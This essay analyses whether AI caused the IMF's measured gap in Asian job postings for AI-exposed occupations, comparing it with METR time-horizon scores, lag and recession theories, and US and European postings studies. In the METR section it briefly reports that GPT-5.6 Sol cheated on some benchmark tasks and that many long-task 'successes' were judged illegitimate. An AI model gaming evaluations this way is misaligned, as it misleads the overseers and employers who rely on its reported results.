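The steady hiring gap, which the IMF takes as a sign that employers still want knowledge workers, could also mean that employers hadn't yet caught up with the technology. On this view, hiring in the spring of 2026 reflected what AI could do a year or more earlier, and a few flat months are weak evidence of what better models will do to vacancies later. The IMF allows for this in one of its scenarios, in which the losses appear all at once in the next downturn.

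### METR's scores beside the IMF's dates

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reported a time horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the leading models, and found that the leading time horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The pace has picked up since. *METR Benchmarking*, Metavert's digest of METR's data, gives a doubling time of 129 days for the period after 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put it at about 3.6 months in November 2026.

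| Model | Release | Time horizon | Full months of IMF data after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes | 14 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 0 |
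| Best public models | November 2026 | Up to 27 hours | 0 |

The score for GPT-5 comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and the scores for the next five models come from Metavert. The last score, 27 hours, comes from Kinniment and colleagues, who used new and harder tasks, so it isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

The IMF pairs the hiring gap with AI that can do one-hour tasks, which fits only the later part of the period when the gap widened. The gap opened over 2024 and 2025, and Metavert puts the time horizon of the leading AI models at about 4 minutes in early 2024 and 15 to 30 minutes late that year. If employers began to cut back early in 2024, they were reacting to AI that could do a few minutes' work, or to something else.

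The scores are also uncertain enough to move these dates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time barely changes under different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The scores themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling time of about four months, an error that large would move the date AI reached a given task length by nearly five months. AI could therefore have reached one-hour tasks as early as the autumn of 2024 or as late as the summer of 2025.

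METR's scores for individual models also show that little of the IMF's data comes from the period when models could do day-long tasks. Only one public model in the table, Claude Opus 4.6, scored above eight hours before the IMF's data ends, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours. GPT-5.4 came out a month later and scored less than half as much.

A time horizon also describes tasks at which the model fails half the time. METR publishes a second score for tasks the model completes 80% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached only 70 minutes on it. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, reached 66 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 49. An employer who needed that level of reliability would have seen AI reach hour-long tasks around the end of 2025, but nothing close to a day's work by April 2026.

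Doublings of the time horizon also differ in how much ability they require. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so there was little reason to expect hiring to fall by the same amount at each doubling.

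Several stronger models arrived after the IMF's data end. METR had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by June, and GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 followed during the year. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. None of them can have affected the job postings that the IMF counted. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would grow almost fourfold in the seven months from the end of April to the end of November.

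Measuring these models has become harder. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of METR's tasks, according to Metavert, and its score is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure but more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR considers neither figure a robust measurement.

### What a lag can explain

Assuming that hiring follows AI's abilities after a fixed delay, the table below uses METR's scores to show which AI employers would have been responding to in April 2026. It also shows when the first effects of AI that can do day-long tasks would appear, taking February 2026 as the date such AI arrived.

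| Lag | Time horizon reflected in April 2026 postings | First effects of day-long AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 12 hours | February 2026 |
| 6 months | A little over 2 hours | August 2026 |
| 12 months | About an hour | February 2027 |
| 18 months | 15 to 30 minutes | August 2027 |
| 24 months | A few minutes | February 2028 |

If hiring takes a year to respond to AI, the IMF's data do not include any response to AI that can do a day's work. This is the simplest reason to think that the levelling off is weak evidence about later job losses.

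A fixed delay can't produce a flat stretch on its own, though. With a lag of a year, postings from May 2025 to April 2026 would reflect the AI of May 2024 to April 2025. The time horizon rose from minutes to about an hour over those months, so hiring for exposed occupations should have kept falling. The delay view can explain the pause only if employers respond in stages. They might first stop advertising for work that a chatbot can do without other changes, then wait a long time before attempting more.

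That is plausible, because the first stage takes almost no effort. A marketing manager who would have hired a junior copywriter can choose not to post the vacancy. Handing a whole process to AI means changing software, responsibilities and other people's jobs, and a firm that does it badly can lose customers.

### Why firms take time

Surveys show firms adopting AI quickly, but they give less evidence of how deeply it has changed their work. *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* (Smith, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the firms in a May 2026 Dallas Fed survey said they used AI, up from 40 percent two years earlier. These firms are in Texas, and adoption in much of Asia is probably lower.

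*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about their firms' use of AI and its effects. Around 70 percent of the firms used AI, but more than 80 percent reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives did expect small job losses later. They forecast that over the next three years AI would reduce employment by 0.7 percent and raise productivity by 1.4 percent.

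Firms can take decades to reorganise around a new technology. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David describes how American factories adopted electricity. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of their mechanical power in 1899 and took about two more decades to reach half. Many owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that drove the machines. The big gains came later, when each machine had its own motor and engineers could lay out the building to suit the work. Software spreads much faster than factory machinery, so the comparison is better evidence that large gains follow reorganisation than that they take 20 years to arrive.

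Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make the general version of this argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on changes in its abilities. If they are right, the time horizon is the wrong measure for the IMF to compare with hiring. But their view doesn't imply a sudden collapse later. If organisations change gradually, losses could also come gradually, giving workers and schools time to adjust.

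Trust adds a delay of its own. Suppose a task takes a person T hours, AI completes it with probability p, checking the result takes v hours, and somebody has to redo the task whenever AI fails. The human time needed with AI is then

v + (1 − p) × T

AI saves time only if its chance of success, p, is greater than v ÷ T, where v is the time needed to check its work and T is the time a person needs to do the task. If AI succeeds half the time at an eight-hour task, a two-hour check reduces the human time to six hours on average. A six-hour check raises it to ten, so the firm is better off without AI. If the model improves and succeeds four times in five, the two-hour check leaves only 3.6 hours of human work. A firm that doesn't yet know how carefully it must check may keep the old method long after the model is good enough.

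METR's own findings suggest that this caution is reasonable. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16 percent of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate. An employer who accepted such work unchecked would pay for tasks that AI only appeared to finish.

Ordinary work is also messier than benchmark tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. The people who set the completion times know little about the project beforehand, and METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. An employee who knows the firm's systems and customers would often be much quicker, so an eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean that AI can replace eight hours of that employee's day.

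Work that requires judgement lags further behind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. Within a year, the newest models had improved from clearly below the required standard to about level with it.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a large gap between benchmark extrapolations and what OpenAI and Google report about their staff's use of AI. One extrapolation for September 2026 is that AI will succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks 26.7 hours long. Naam calculates that this length is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). These ratios probably exaggerate the gap. Naam notes critics' objection that some tasks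 may be impossible. For example, if nobody could have completed a quarter of the tasks that staff handed over, no model could reach 80 percent at any length.

OpenAI's own account, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), is less extreme but supports the same conclusion. In March 2026, shortly before the IMF's data end, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 23 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. OpenAI is one of the companies best placed to use AI, so an insurer in Manila or Jakarta was unlikely to be doing better. By October the share had doubled to 46 percent, which is a reason to expect more pressure on hiring than the data to April could show.

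### Recessions as the moment of change

Some economists argue that firms postpone automation in good times and carry it out in recessions, when interrupting work loses them less profit. If reorganising an office costs a firm $100,000 in lost profit when orders are strong and $30,000 when they are weak, a change worth $70,000 is profitable only in a slump. Firms also have to cut staff in recessions, and managers can rebuild with fewer people when demand returns.

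Jaimovich and Siu (2020), in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, found this pattern in American employment. They studied routine occupations, such as clerical and assembly-line work, whose tasks follow set procedures. About nine-tenths of the jobs these occupations lost since the mid-1980s disappeared within a year of a recession. In earlier decades routine jobs came back during recoveries, but they mostly didn't after the recessions of 1990–91, 2001 and 2007–09. Someone looking at a few calm years between recessions would have concluded that automation had stopped.

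The delay view offers a similar explanation for the levelling-off the IMF found, but Asia has had no regional recession to test it since the gap opened. Lee reports that the IMF forecasts growth in Asia and the Pacific of 4.8 percent in 2026 and 4.4 percent in 2027, so that test may not come soon.

The parallel has limits. Jaimovich and Siu had only three recessions to study after the pattern changed, and many routine jobs are in manufacturing and construction, which shrink in any downturn, so the timing alone doesn't prove that technology destroyed the jobs. They also measured employment, whereas the IMF counts vacancies. The gap in postings opened while Asian economies were growing, so employers evidently don't need a recession to hire fewer people for exposed occupations, though they may still need one to eliminate existing jobs.

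In *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, Hershbein and Kahn (2018) used data much closer to the IMF's, American online postings from Burning Glass, a firm that later became part of Lightcast. They compared cities that the 2007–09 recession hit hard with cities that it hit lightly. In the hard-hit cities, employers became more likely to ask for education, experience, and analytical and computer skills, and the difference was still there at the end of 2015.

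If employers had raised their requirements only because qualified applicants were plentiful, they should have relaxed them once unemployment fell. Hershbein and Kahn also found that the firms whose requirements rose most invested more in information technology. The change was strongest in routine office work, which overlaps a good deal with the occupations most exposed to AI.

This supports the idea that a recession could speed up the use of AI, but it only weakly supports the forecast that exposed occupations will lose their vacancies. Hershbein and Kahn found that wages in routine office occupations rose relative to others as employers raised their requirements. Employers were changing what they wanted from these workers, much as the IMF says they are doing now. A recession in Asia could therefore lead to more postings that list AI skills, whether or not the hiring gap widens.

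### The IMF's scenarios and the statements in Bangkok

Lee reports that the chapter describes three possible paths. In the slow one, constraints hold back AI's effects. In the fast one, the effects on the labour market appear all at once in the next downturn. The third is more disruptive and raises policy questions that the chapter leaves open, such as how to tax the profits from AI and what rights workers should have over their know-how.

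The hiring gap to April 2026 doesn't show which of the first two paths is correct, because both allow for a flat stretch while the economy is growing. Lee considers the fast path the most realistic and expects firms to try out AI during growth, then decide in a downturn how many people they need. That fits the American evidence on employment, but it is a judgement about Asian firms that nobody has yet been able to test.

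At the annual meetings, three days before the IMF published the chapter, Georgieva also allowed that displacement might come later. She said that AI was shifting demand for people rather than reducing it, but Fore's *IMF chief warns AI’s ‘slow-moving tsunami’ is coming* (2026) quotes her as adding, "That may not be the case in the future." She was most concerned about young people, because the routine jobs in which they used to start a career may disappear. The Irish Times' *‘A slow-moving tsunami’* (2026) reports that she also warned that AI could tilt the economy towards capital and away from labour.

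Singapore's president, Tharman Shanmugaratnam, said at the same event that demand for graduates' first jobs was already falling. Fore adds that 74.4 percent of Singapore's university graduates found full-time work in 2025, down from 79.4 percent in 2024. One year's fall could have many causes, and the figure covers graduates in every field. Tharman urged governments to treat the problem as long-term and structural, and not to wait for a crisis.

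Ajay Banga, the World Bank's president, talked mainly about workers whom the hiring gap barely covers. He promoted what the bank calls small AI, cheap tools for particular tasks. Liu reports that he gave the example of a farmer in India who can't read but could identify a crop disease by pointing a basic phone at a leaf. Geo News reported that Banga expected large productivity gains for farmers, health services and teachers in emerging markets. These tools are meant to help people do their existing jobs. They also have to work on old phones with poor connections, which suggests that many places are far from handing office work to AI agents.

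Some leaders of AI companies expect much larger and faster job losses. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made one of the strongest forecasts in May 2025, when he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. The five years end in May 2030, so steady job postings in April 2026 don't refute his forecast. But the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues, who do the hiring, expected a reduction of less than 1 percent over three years. Both forecasts can be right only if the losses come very late and very suddenly.

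### How long a lag is too long

Critics can reply that the delay view is impossible to refute unless it states how long the lag will last. Its supporters can interpret a widening hiring gap as a sign that displacement has arrived and a flat one as a sign that it is still coming. Each new model release makes this worse by giving forecasters a reason to start counting the lag again.

Testing this view requires choosing in advance both the lag and the model from which it is counted. Claude Opus 4.6 is a reasonable starting point because it was the first public model with a time horizon of more than a working day. With a lag of 18 months, the gap should then start widening by about August 2027. If it were still near 10 percent at the end of 2028, after more than a year of further postings, that version of the view would be wrong. Changing the lag to five years at that point would mean making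 a different and much weaker claim about the speed of displacement.

If slow adoption is protecting jobs, firms that adopt AI early should be the first to cut vacancies exposed to it. So far, however, the IMF has found that the roughly 6 percent of firms that ask for AI skills hire faster than others. This is only limited evidence against the delay view, because adoption may not be the reason these firms are growing. Firms that have reorganised whole departments around AI would provide better evidence than firms that mention it in a job posting.

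A recession would be the most direct test of the fast scenario. If that scenario is right, postings for exposed occupations should fall further than other postings in the industries that lost the most orders, and should not catch up in the recovery. Researchers would need to compare this with downturns before ChatGPT, because employers may always cut office hiring more than other hiring when sales fall. If postings for exposed occupations fell no further behind than in those downturns, or caught up just as quickly, there would be no sign of hidden displacement.

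## The case that AI caused little of the decline

The IMF's explanation and the delay view both assume that AI caused the hiring gap. A third view is that most of the gap has other causes, such as high borrowing costs or the end of the pandemic technology boom. The levelling off could then mean that employers who had recruited too many people have finished cutting back and are returning to normal hiring. In that case, it would be very weak evidence about the limits of AI's effect.

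Even if this view is right, AI's effect could be growing while the gap stays flat. For example, the hiring cycle might account for 8 points of a 10-point gap and AI for 2. If a recovery then cut the cycle's part to 5 points while AI's part grew to 5, the gap would stay at 10. Hiring does seem to be recovering in the United States. Berger (2026) wrote in September, in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, that this year's labour-market recovery had regained some momentum after a pause of a few months.

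### American postings diverged before ChatGPT

The best evidence for this view is also American. In the Liberty Street Economics post, New York Fed economists Richard Audoly, Miles Guerin and Giorgio Topa ran an event study on Lightcast job postings from 2018 to 2025. They compared occupations that score at least 0.2 on Anthropic's exposure measure with all others in each quarter, using the third quarter of 2022 as the base. They weighted each occupation by its 2019 vacancies. Other cut-offs gave similar results.

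Postings for the more exposed occupations fell relative to the rest, but the fall began before 2022. The economists found no clear further break in the trend after ChatGPT's release, and the gap stopped widening after 2023. They conclude that AI may be contributing to the slowdown in hiring but isn't the main cause.

They also argue that the gap would not stay steady if AI were gradually displacing workers. This is their weaker argument, since the IMF's explanation also leads to a steady gap. The early start of the decline is much harder to explain, because a chatbot released a year later can't have caused it.

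Higher interest rates can't have started the American decline either, because the Federal Reserve didn't begin raising them until March 2022. The reopening after the pandemic may have started it, because restaurants, hotels and warehouses recruited heavily in 2021, mostly for work with little exposure to AI. That alone would have lowered postings for office work relative to other jobs. Comparing occupations within the same industry would have removed most of this effect, but the New York Fed economists didn't do so. The early decline may therefore be partly a shift between industries, and applying the IMF's method to the same American postings would show how much.

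A second event study compared junior with senior postings in highly exposed occupations, using Lightcast's labels. If AI were taking over beginners' tasks, junior postings should have fallen more than senior ones after 2022. The gap between the two moved up and down without a clear trend, as it would if employers were hiring fewer office workers of every kind. In the New York Fed's business surveys, significantly more firms said they were retraining workers in exposed occupations than said they were hiring fewer.

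The American gap stopped widening after 2023, just before the Asian one opened, so the cause of the first can't explain the second unless something also explains the delay. Not all studies of American postings agree with the New York Fed, however. Liu, Wang and Yu, writing for the World Bank, do find an effect of AI.

### Employers that adopt AI

Liu and Webber (2026), of the Federal Reserve Board, studied employers instead of occupations. In *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, a note from March, they examined whether industries and firms that adopt AI go on to post fewer jobs. The note covers September 2023 to November 2025.

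For industries, Liu and Webber used a Census Bureau survey of about 1.2 million businesses on whether they had used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services. About 10 percent had. They related AI adoption in each of 72 industries to its firms' postings 1, 3, 6 and 12 months later. The table shows their estimates converted into the difference in postings between an industry where 10 percent of businesses use AI and one where none do.

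| Time after adoption | Difference in postings | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | +3.5% | −0.7% to +7.8% |
| 3 months | +2.9% | −1.6% to +7.6% |
| 6 months | −0.3% | −3.9% to +3.4% |
| 12 months | +5.1% | −1.6% to +12.2% |

None of these differences is statistically distinguishable from zero, but the ranges all exclude a fall of 4 percent, three of them clearly and the fourth only just. Total postings would fall by that much if AI cut postings for exposed occupations by 10 percent and these made up 40 percent of all postings. However, industries with money to spend may both adopt AI and hire more people, which would hide any postings lost to AI. Liu and Webber raise this possibility and say that the relationship is probably not causal.

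The study measured each firm's AI adoption by the share of its earlier job postings that required AI or machine-learning skills. It compared each of more than a million firms with its own past. At the average level of adoption, postings were 0.13 percent higher one month later and no different after a year.

That casts some doubt on the IMF's finding that adopting firms hire more. The two measures of adoption are similar, and 5.5 percent of American firms asked for AI skills in 2025, close to the IMF's 6 percent for Asia. Yet the hiring advantage for American adopters is tiny and short-lived. Perhaps Asian firms gain more from AI, but the IMF's result may also reflect firms that were growing anyway.

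Liu and Webber caution that they counted all of a firm's postings together, so they could have missed a heavy loss in some occupations if firms hired for other work instead. A hiring gap as large as the IMF's could exist at every firm in their data without lowering total postings.

### Changes in the jobs people hold

The Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale University, studies which occupations Americans work in. If AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people would be working in the occupations most at risk. *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, the researchers' account for Brookings, reports that the labour market was broadly stable in the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

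Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* describes their main tool, a dissimilarity index. Such an index usually takes the form

D = ½ × Σₒ |sₒₜ − sₒ₀|

where sₒ₀ is occupation o's share of all workers at the start and sₒₜ is its share at time t. If three occupations go from 30, 30 and 40 percent of workers to 28, 31 and 41 percent, the changes add up to 4 points and the index is 2 percent. Two workers in 100 would have to switch occupation to restore the old mix. The researchers found that the American mix was changing faster than in the past, but only slightly, and that the faster change began before AI was common at work. The New York Fed economists found the same order of events in job postings.

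The later updates have not changed the conclusion. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reported in June 2026 that occupations were shifting much as they did when computers spread in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s, though the change was somewhat sharper in the first months. According to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*, the analysis of 14 October 2026 again found no clear link between AI use and employment.

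These results rule out mass displacement in the United States, but they are too coarse to rule out a hiring gap. If highly exposed occupations shrank from 40 to 39 percent of all jobs, the index could rise by as little as one point, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary change. A drop in vacancies also takes years to change the number of people in an occupation.

New graduates should feel a shortage of vacancies sooner, since nearly all of them need to find a job. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) studied American unemployment in June, July and August 2026 because they thought this might be the first year when AI was used widely enough at work to affect graduates noticeably. Recent graduates' unemployment didn't jump compared with earlier summers, and it didn't rise significantly relative to that of older graduates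 or young people without a degree. Including people who wanted a job but didn't count as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but it still didn't increase significantly in 2026.

Evidence on jobs in Asia is more limited. Haberler's *Asya'da yapay zeka istihdamı dönüştürüyor, ASEAN'da 80 milyon çalışan etkilenebilir* (2026) reports that the ILO has found no evidence of widespread job losses in Southeast Asia, where about 80 million people work in occupations that AI could affect.

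### Shocks that comparing within an industry doesn't remove

The IMF's comparison within country, industry and month removes any shock that changes all of an industry's postings by the same percentage. To see what it leaves in, write the change in an occupation's postings since the base month as

Δ log Pₒ = γ + β × Eₒ + uₒ

Here γ is the change common to the whole industry in that country, β is AI's effect, Eₒ is 1 for more exposed occupations and 0 for the rest, and uₒ is any other shock to that occupation. Subtracting the average for the less exposed group from the average for the more exposed group gives

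estimated gap = β + (average u, more exposed − average u, less exposed)

The common change γ cancels out, but the difference between the other shocks remains. In the following example, AI has no effect on a country's manufacturers.

| What happens | Postings for programmers | Postings for drivers | Hiring gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0% |
| A slump cuts all hiring by 20% | 800 | 800 | 0% |
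| Manufacturers also cancel software projects | 720 | 800 | 10% |

The industry control removes the slump completely, but the effect of the cancelled projects stays in the estimate and is indistinguishable from an effect of AI. A larger sample doesn't fix this if manufacturers everywhere cancel software projects at the same time.

### Higher interest rates

High interest rates make employers postpone work that takes years to pay off. A software system that will earn $100,000 in five years is worth about $90,600 today at an interest rate of 2 percent, but $74,700 at 6 percent. A driver's work pays off within weeks, so its value barely changes. The IMF's comparison removes the general slowdown that high rates cause in a country and the extra slowdown in industries that borrow heavily, such as construction, but it doesn't remove a shift from programmers to drivers within an industry.

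Interest rates fit the timing poorly, though. Most of the big increases came in 2022 and 2023, while the Asian gap opened in 2024 and 2025, so rates could explain the gap only if employers reacted slowly. Asian central banks also moved in different directions in 2024, when China's cut rates and Japan's raised its rate from below zero. If borrowing costs caused the gap, it should be wider in the countries where they rose most and begin to close as they fall. The IMF could check the first prediction with its job postings data.

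### The end of the pandemic technology boom

Technology companies recruited heavily in 2020 and 2021, when people in lockdown worked and shopped online, and many began mass layoffs in late 2022. If they cut every kind of job equally, the IMF's comparison removes the whole resulting fall in hiring. But many programmers work for banks, shops and manufacturers, which had also rushed to build online services. A retailer that finished its online shop in 2021 needs fewer new programmers afterwards but just as many shop assistants, and the IMF's comparison leaves that difference in the hiring gap.

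The end of a boom explains the levelling off better than interest rates do. After a boom, hiring returns to normal and stays there, so the gap would open and then remain the same size.

American payroll data suggest that the technology industry doesn't account for the whole decline. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found that the relative fall in employment among young workers in exposed occupations remained when they left out technology firms. They also controlled for shocks to each firm as a whole, which is stricter than the IMF's control for industries. But a firm that cancels its software projects and keeps its delivery service would still distort the comparison.

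### Remote work

A decline in remote work could reduce postings for desk jobs without reducing the number of vacancies. An employer might advertise one remote job in ten cities to attract more applicants, then advertise it in only one city after calling staff back to the office. Software that counts each location as a separate vacancy would record a fall from ten postings to one.

Comparing occupations within an industry doesn't remove the effect of remote work, because the same insurer may employ remote analysts and on-site cleaners. The IMF's control for remote work should remove most of it if the control lets the effect of remote suitability vary from month to month. A constant effect would add nothing, because the analysis already accounts for each occupation's normal level of postings. The control also relies on a score for whether people could do a job from home, which may differ from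 whether employers allow it.

Fairlie and Wu compared occupations in the summer of 2026 and found some evidence that unemployment among recent graduates was higher where more remote work was available. Jobs that people can do from home are often ones that AI can help with, or that somebody in another country can do for less, so the link could have several causes.

### Offshoring

When a bank in Singapore moves analysts' jobs to India, its Singaporean postings for analysts fall relative to those for security guards. The IMF's comparison doesn't remove this effect, because the move affects only some of the bank's occupations. The remote-work control removes part of it, since the jobs easiest to move abroad are usually ones people can do from home.

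When jobs move between Asian countries, the regional average can show a gap even if the total number of postings stays the same. If analyst postings go from 1,000 to 900 in Singapore and from 10,000 to 10,100 in India, they fall 10 percent in Singapore and rise 1 percent in India. If each country counts equally and postings in other occupations don't change, the average shows a gap of 4.5 percentage points. If the IMF weighted countries by their postings, the gap would almost disappear.

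Asia also receives a lot of office work from richer countries elsewhere. If American and European firms moved more of it to India and the Philippines, job postings for exposed occupations would rise in those two countries, and the IMF would underestimate the effect of AI. Offshoring therefore explains a decline in the United States better than one across Asia.

### How much the months before ChatGPT settle

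The IMF can reply that in Asia the two groups moved almost together before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. This answers the New York Fed's main objection well, because the Asian gap doesn't appear to continue an older decline. It also counts against the technology boom as an explanation, because if the boom had favoured exposed occupations within each industry, their postings should have pulled ahead before the release and fallen back later.

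The strength of this answer depends on how far back the postings go. A series that began in 2021 would start in the middle of the boom and miss the rise. A slow trend could also go undetected in a short series. With 22 months of estimates before the release and a standard error of 1 point for each, a relative decline of up to 0.07 points a month would be statistically indistinguishable from no trend. At that maximum rate, the decline would have added up to about 2.7 points by April 2026, more than a quarter of the gap. But a steady trend couldn't explain why most of the gap opened in 2024 and 2025.

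Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023 and technology companies laid off many people, yet hiring for exposed occupations in Asia changed little until 2024. If those shocks had hit exposed occupations much harder than others, the gap should have opened sooner. This makes it less likely that rates or the end of the technology boom explain most of the gap, though their effects could have been delayed, as could the effect of AI after the release.

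Neither period can rule out something new in 2024 or 2025, such as widespread cuts to office budgets. On balance, the evidence that AI didn't start the decline is strong for the United States and much weaker for Asia, where AI probably caused some of the gap, though nobody has shown how much. A better test would compare occupations that depend on the same budgets but differ in how much of the work AI can do, such as programmers and hardware engineers at the same electronics firms. Cancelled projects would reduce hiring for both, so a gap between them would be harder to blame on interest rates or the end of the boom.

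## Whether the decline has levelled off in other data

Economists have used similar methods to study job postings in the United States, Europe and South Asia. Several report that the gap between more and less exposed groups grew for longer than it did in the IMF's Asian data. But some of their data end too early to contradict the IMF, and they define the more exposed group in different ways.

### The World Bank's estimate for the United States

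*Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI*, a World Bank working paper (Liu, Wang and Yu, 2025), examined 285 million Lightcast job postings from the start of 2018 to June 2025. After ChatGPT's release, postings for occupations where AI could more easily replace workers fell by an average of 12 percent relative to postings for other occupations. The gap grew from 6 percent in the first year to 18 percent by the third.

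Liu and colleagues distinguish exposure to AI from vulnerability to substitution, which is how likely employers are in practice to replace workers with AI. The paper splits occupations at the median of a substitution score. Its data, listed in *Reproducibility package for Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI* (2025), include the ILO's exposure scores and the complementarity scores that Pizzinelli and colleagues built at the IMF.

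They then compared occupations with similar exposure but different substitution scores. Suppose AI cuts postings for telemarketers by 20 percent and doesn't affect postings for lawyers, who are about equally exposed. This comparison gives a gap of 20 percent. Sorting by exposure alone would put both jobs in the same group and, if they are equally common, show a fall of only 10 percent.

In the World Bank's figures, too, the gap may have been growing more slowly by the end. The third year contains only two quarters of data. If every quarter counts equally, an overall average of 12 percent implies an average gap of about 15 percent in 2024. The gap would then have widened by 9 points from the first year to the second and by 3 points from the second to the third. This is only a rough inference, because the published figures are rounded and a regression average isn't a simple mean.

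The losses were much larger in administrative support (40 percent) and professional services (30 percent). They were also larger than average for jobs that don't require an advanced degree (18 percent) or long experience (20 percent). The New York Fed, by contrast, found no clear difference between junior and senior postings.

### Texas

Samuel Dodini and Tucker Smith, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, compared occupations within the same industry, as the IMF did. They scored each occupation using Anthropic's estimate of the share of its tasks that AI can automate, which is based on actual use. Medical records technicians score nearly 5 percent, while software developers and web designers are among the highest.

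Dodini and Smith report the difference in postings between two occupations whose exposure scores are 10 percentage points apart. In Texas, postings for the more exposed occupation had fallen 5 percent relative to the other's by the end of 2023, and about 8 percent by the first quarter of 2025. They got similar results for the whole United States.

That national result conflicts with the New York Fed's, which showed no clear break after ChatGPT's release, although both teams used Lightcast postings and an exposure score from Anthropic. Shifts between industries, which the New York Fed economists didn't adjust for, may partly explain the disagreement. The methods may also matter. The New York Fed divided occupations into two groups, while Dodini and Smith estimated the effect of each extra point of exposure, which gives more weight to the most exposed jobs.

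Dodini and Smith also followed Texas firms that were in the data throughout the period, and scored each firm's exposure to AI by the jobs it had advertised before ChatGPT's release. By mid-2024 the more exposed firms were posting 5 to 6 percent fewer jobs, and by early 2026 the drop was 8 to 9 percent. Since these firms all survived, the decline can't be due only to exposed firms closing or to new firms needing fewer people.

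On these figures, the gap between firms widened by about 0.3 percentage points a month until mid-2024, and by about 0.15 points a month after that. The IMF could easily have missed a decline at the slower rate, even with a full year of flat estimates.

The Texas gap may have levelled off, since the estimate for occupations had already reached about 8 percent in early 2025 and the estimate for firms was 8–9 percent a year later. These are different kinds of estimate, but Dodini and Smith found no statistically significant difference between the two.

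Dodini and Smith calculate that AI reduced total online job postings in Texas by 1.8 percent in 2024 and 2.6 percent in 2025. This rise doesn't show that the effect was still growing during 2025, because an effect that grew throughout 2024 and then held steady would also have a higher average in 2025.

### France, Germany and Sweden

The most recent figures come from AI-LERT, an indicator that the credit insurer Coface publishes with a French research group, the Observatory for Threatened and Emerging Jobs. *AI and employment* (Gibson, 2026) describes the indicator's results up to the third quarter of 2026, five months after the IMF's data end.

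AI-LERT uses vacancies on the website of France Travail, the French public employment service, and compares occupations within the same sector. By the third quarter of 2026, postings for an occupation with 10 percentage points more exposure to AI had grown 12.4 percent less since the third quarter of 2022. The gap first appeared in the third quarter of 2023 and has grown since. The equivalent figures are 10.8 percent for Germany and 10.2 percent for Sweden.

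Postings in sales, accounting, human resources, IT, consultancy, law, and research and development were 20 to 35 percent below the level predicted from hiring in their sectors. Over a year, that amounts to a shortfall of more than 100,000 vacancies. Manual jobs, health care, security, and cleaning showed no significant decline.

The shortfall also affected jobs for experienced workers:

| Experience required | Gap in France |
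|---|---|
| Less than one year | 14.0% |
| One to two years | 19.4% |
| Two to four years | 14.1% |
| More than four years | 16.0% |

The differences between these groups aren't statistically significant, so the table doesn't show that people with one or two years' experience fared worst. It does count against the idea that AI affects only beginners. Aurélien Duthoit, the Coface economist who wrote the study with Axelle Arquié of the Observatory, points out that a firm can cut back quietly by not replacing an employee who leaves. That employee may well have worked there for years.

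All four figures are higher than the overall gap of 12.4 percent, which is odd for a gap that is supposed to be growing. A possible reason, given in Le Fil IA's *Métiers exposés à l’IA* (2026), is that the figures by experience are for the second quarter of 2026 and the overall figure is for the third. The gap may have narrowed over the summer, or the season may have distorted the spring figures, because they are compared with a third quarter and office hiring may follow a different calendar from other hiring. Vacancies that don't specify experience could also pull the overall figure down. The phrase "growing since 2023" describes three years and doesn't establish that the gap was still growing in 2026.

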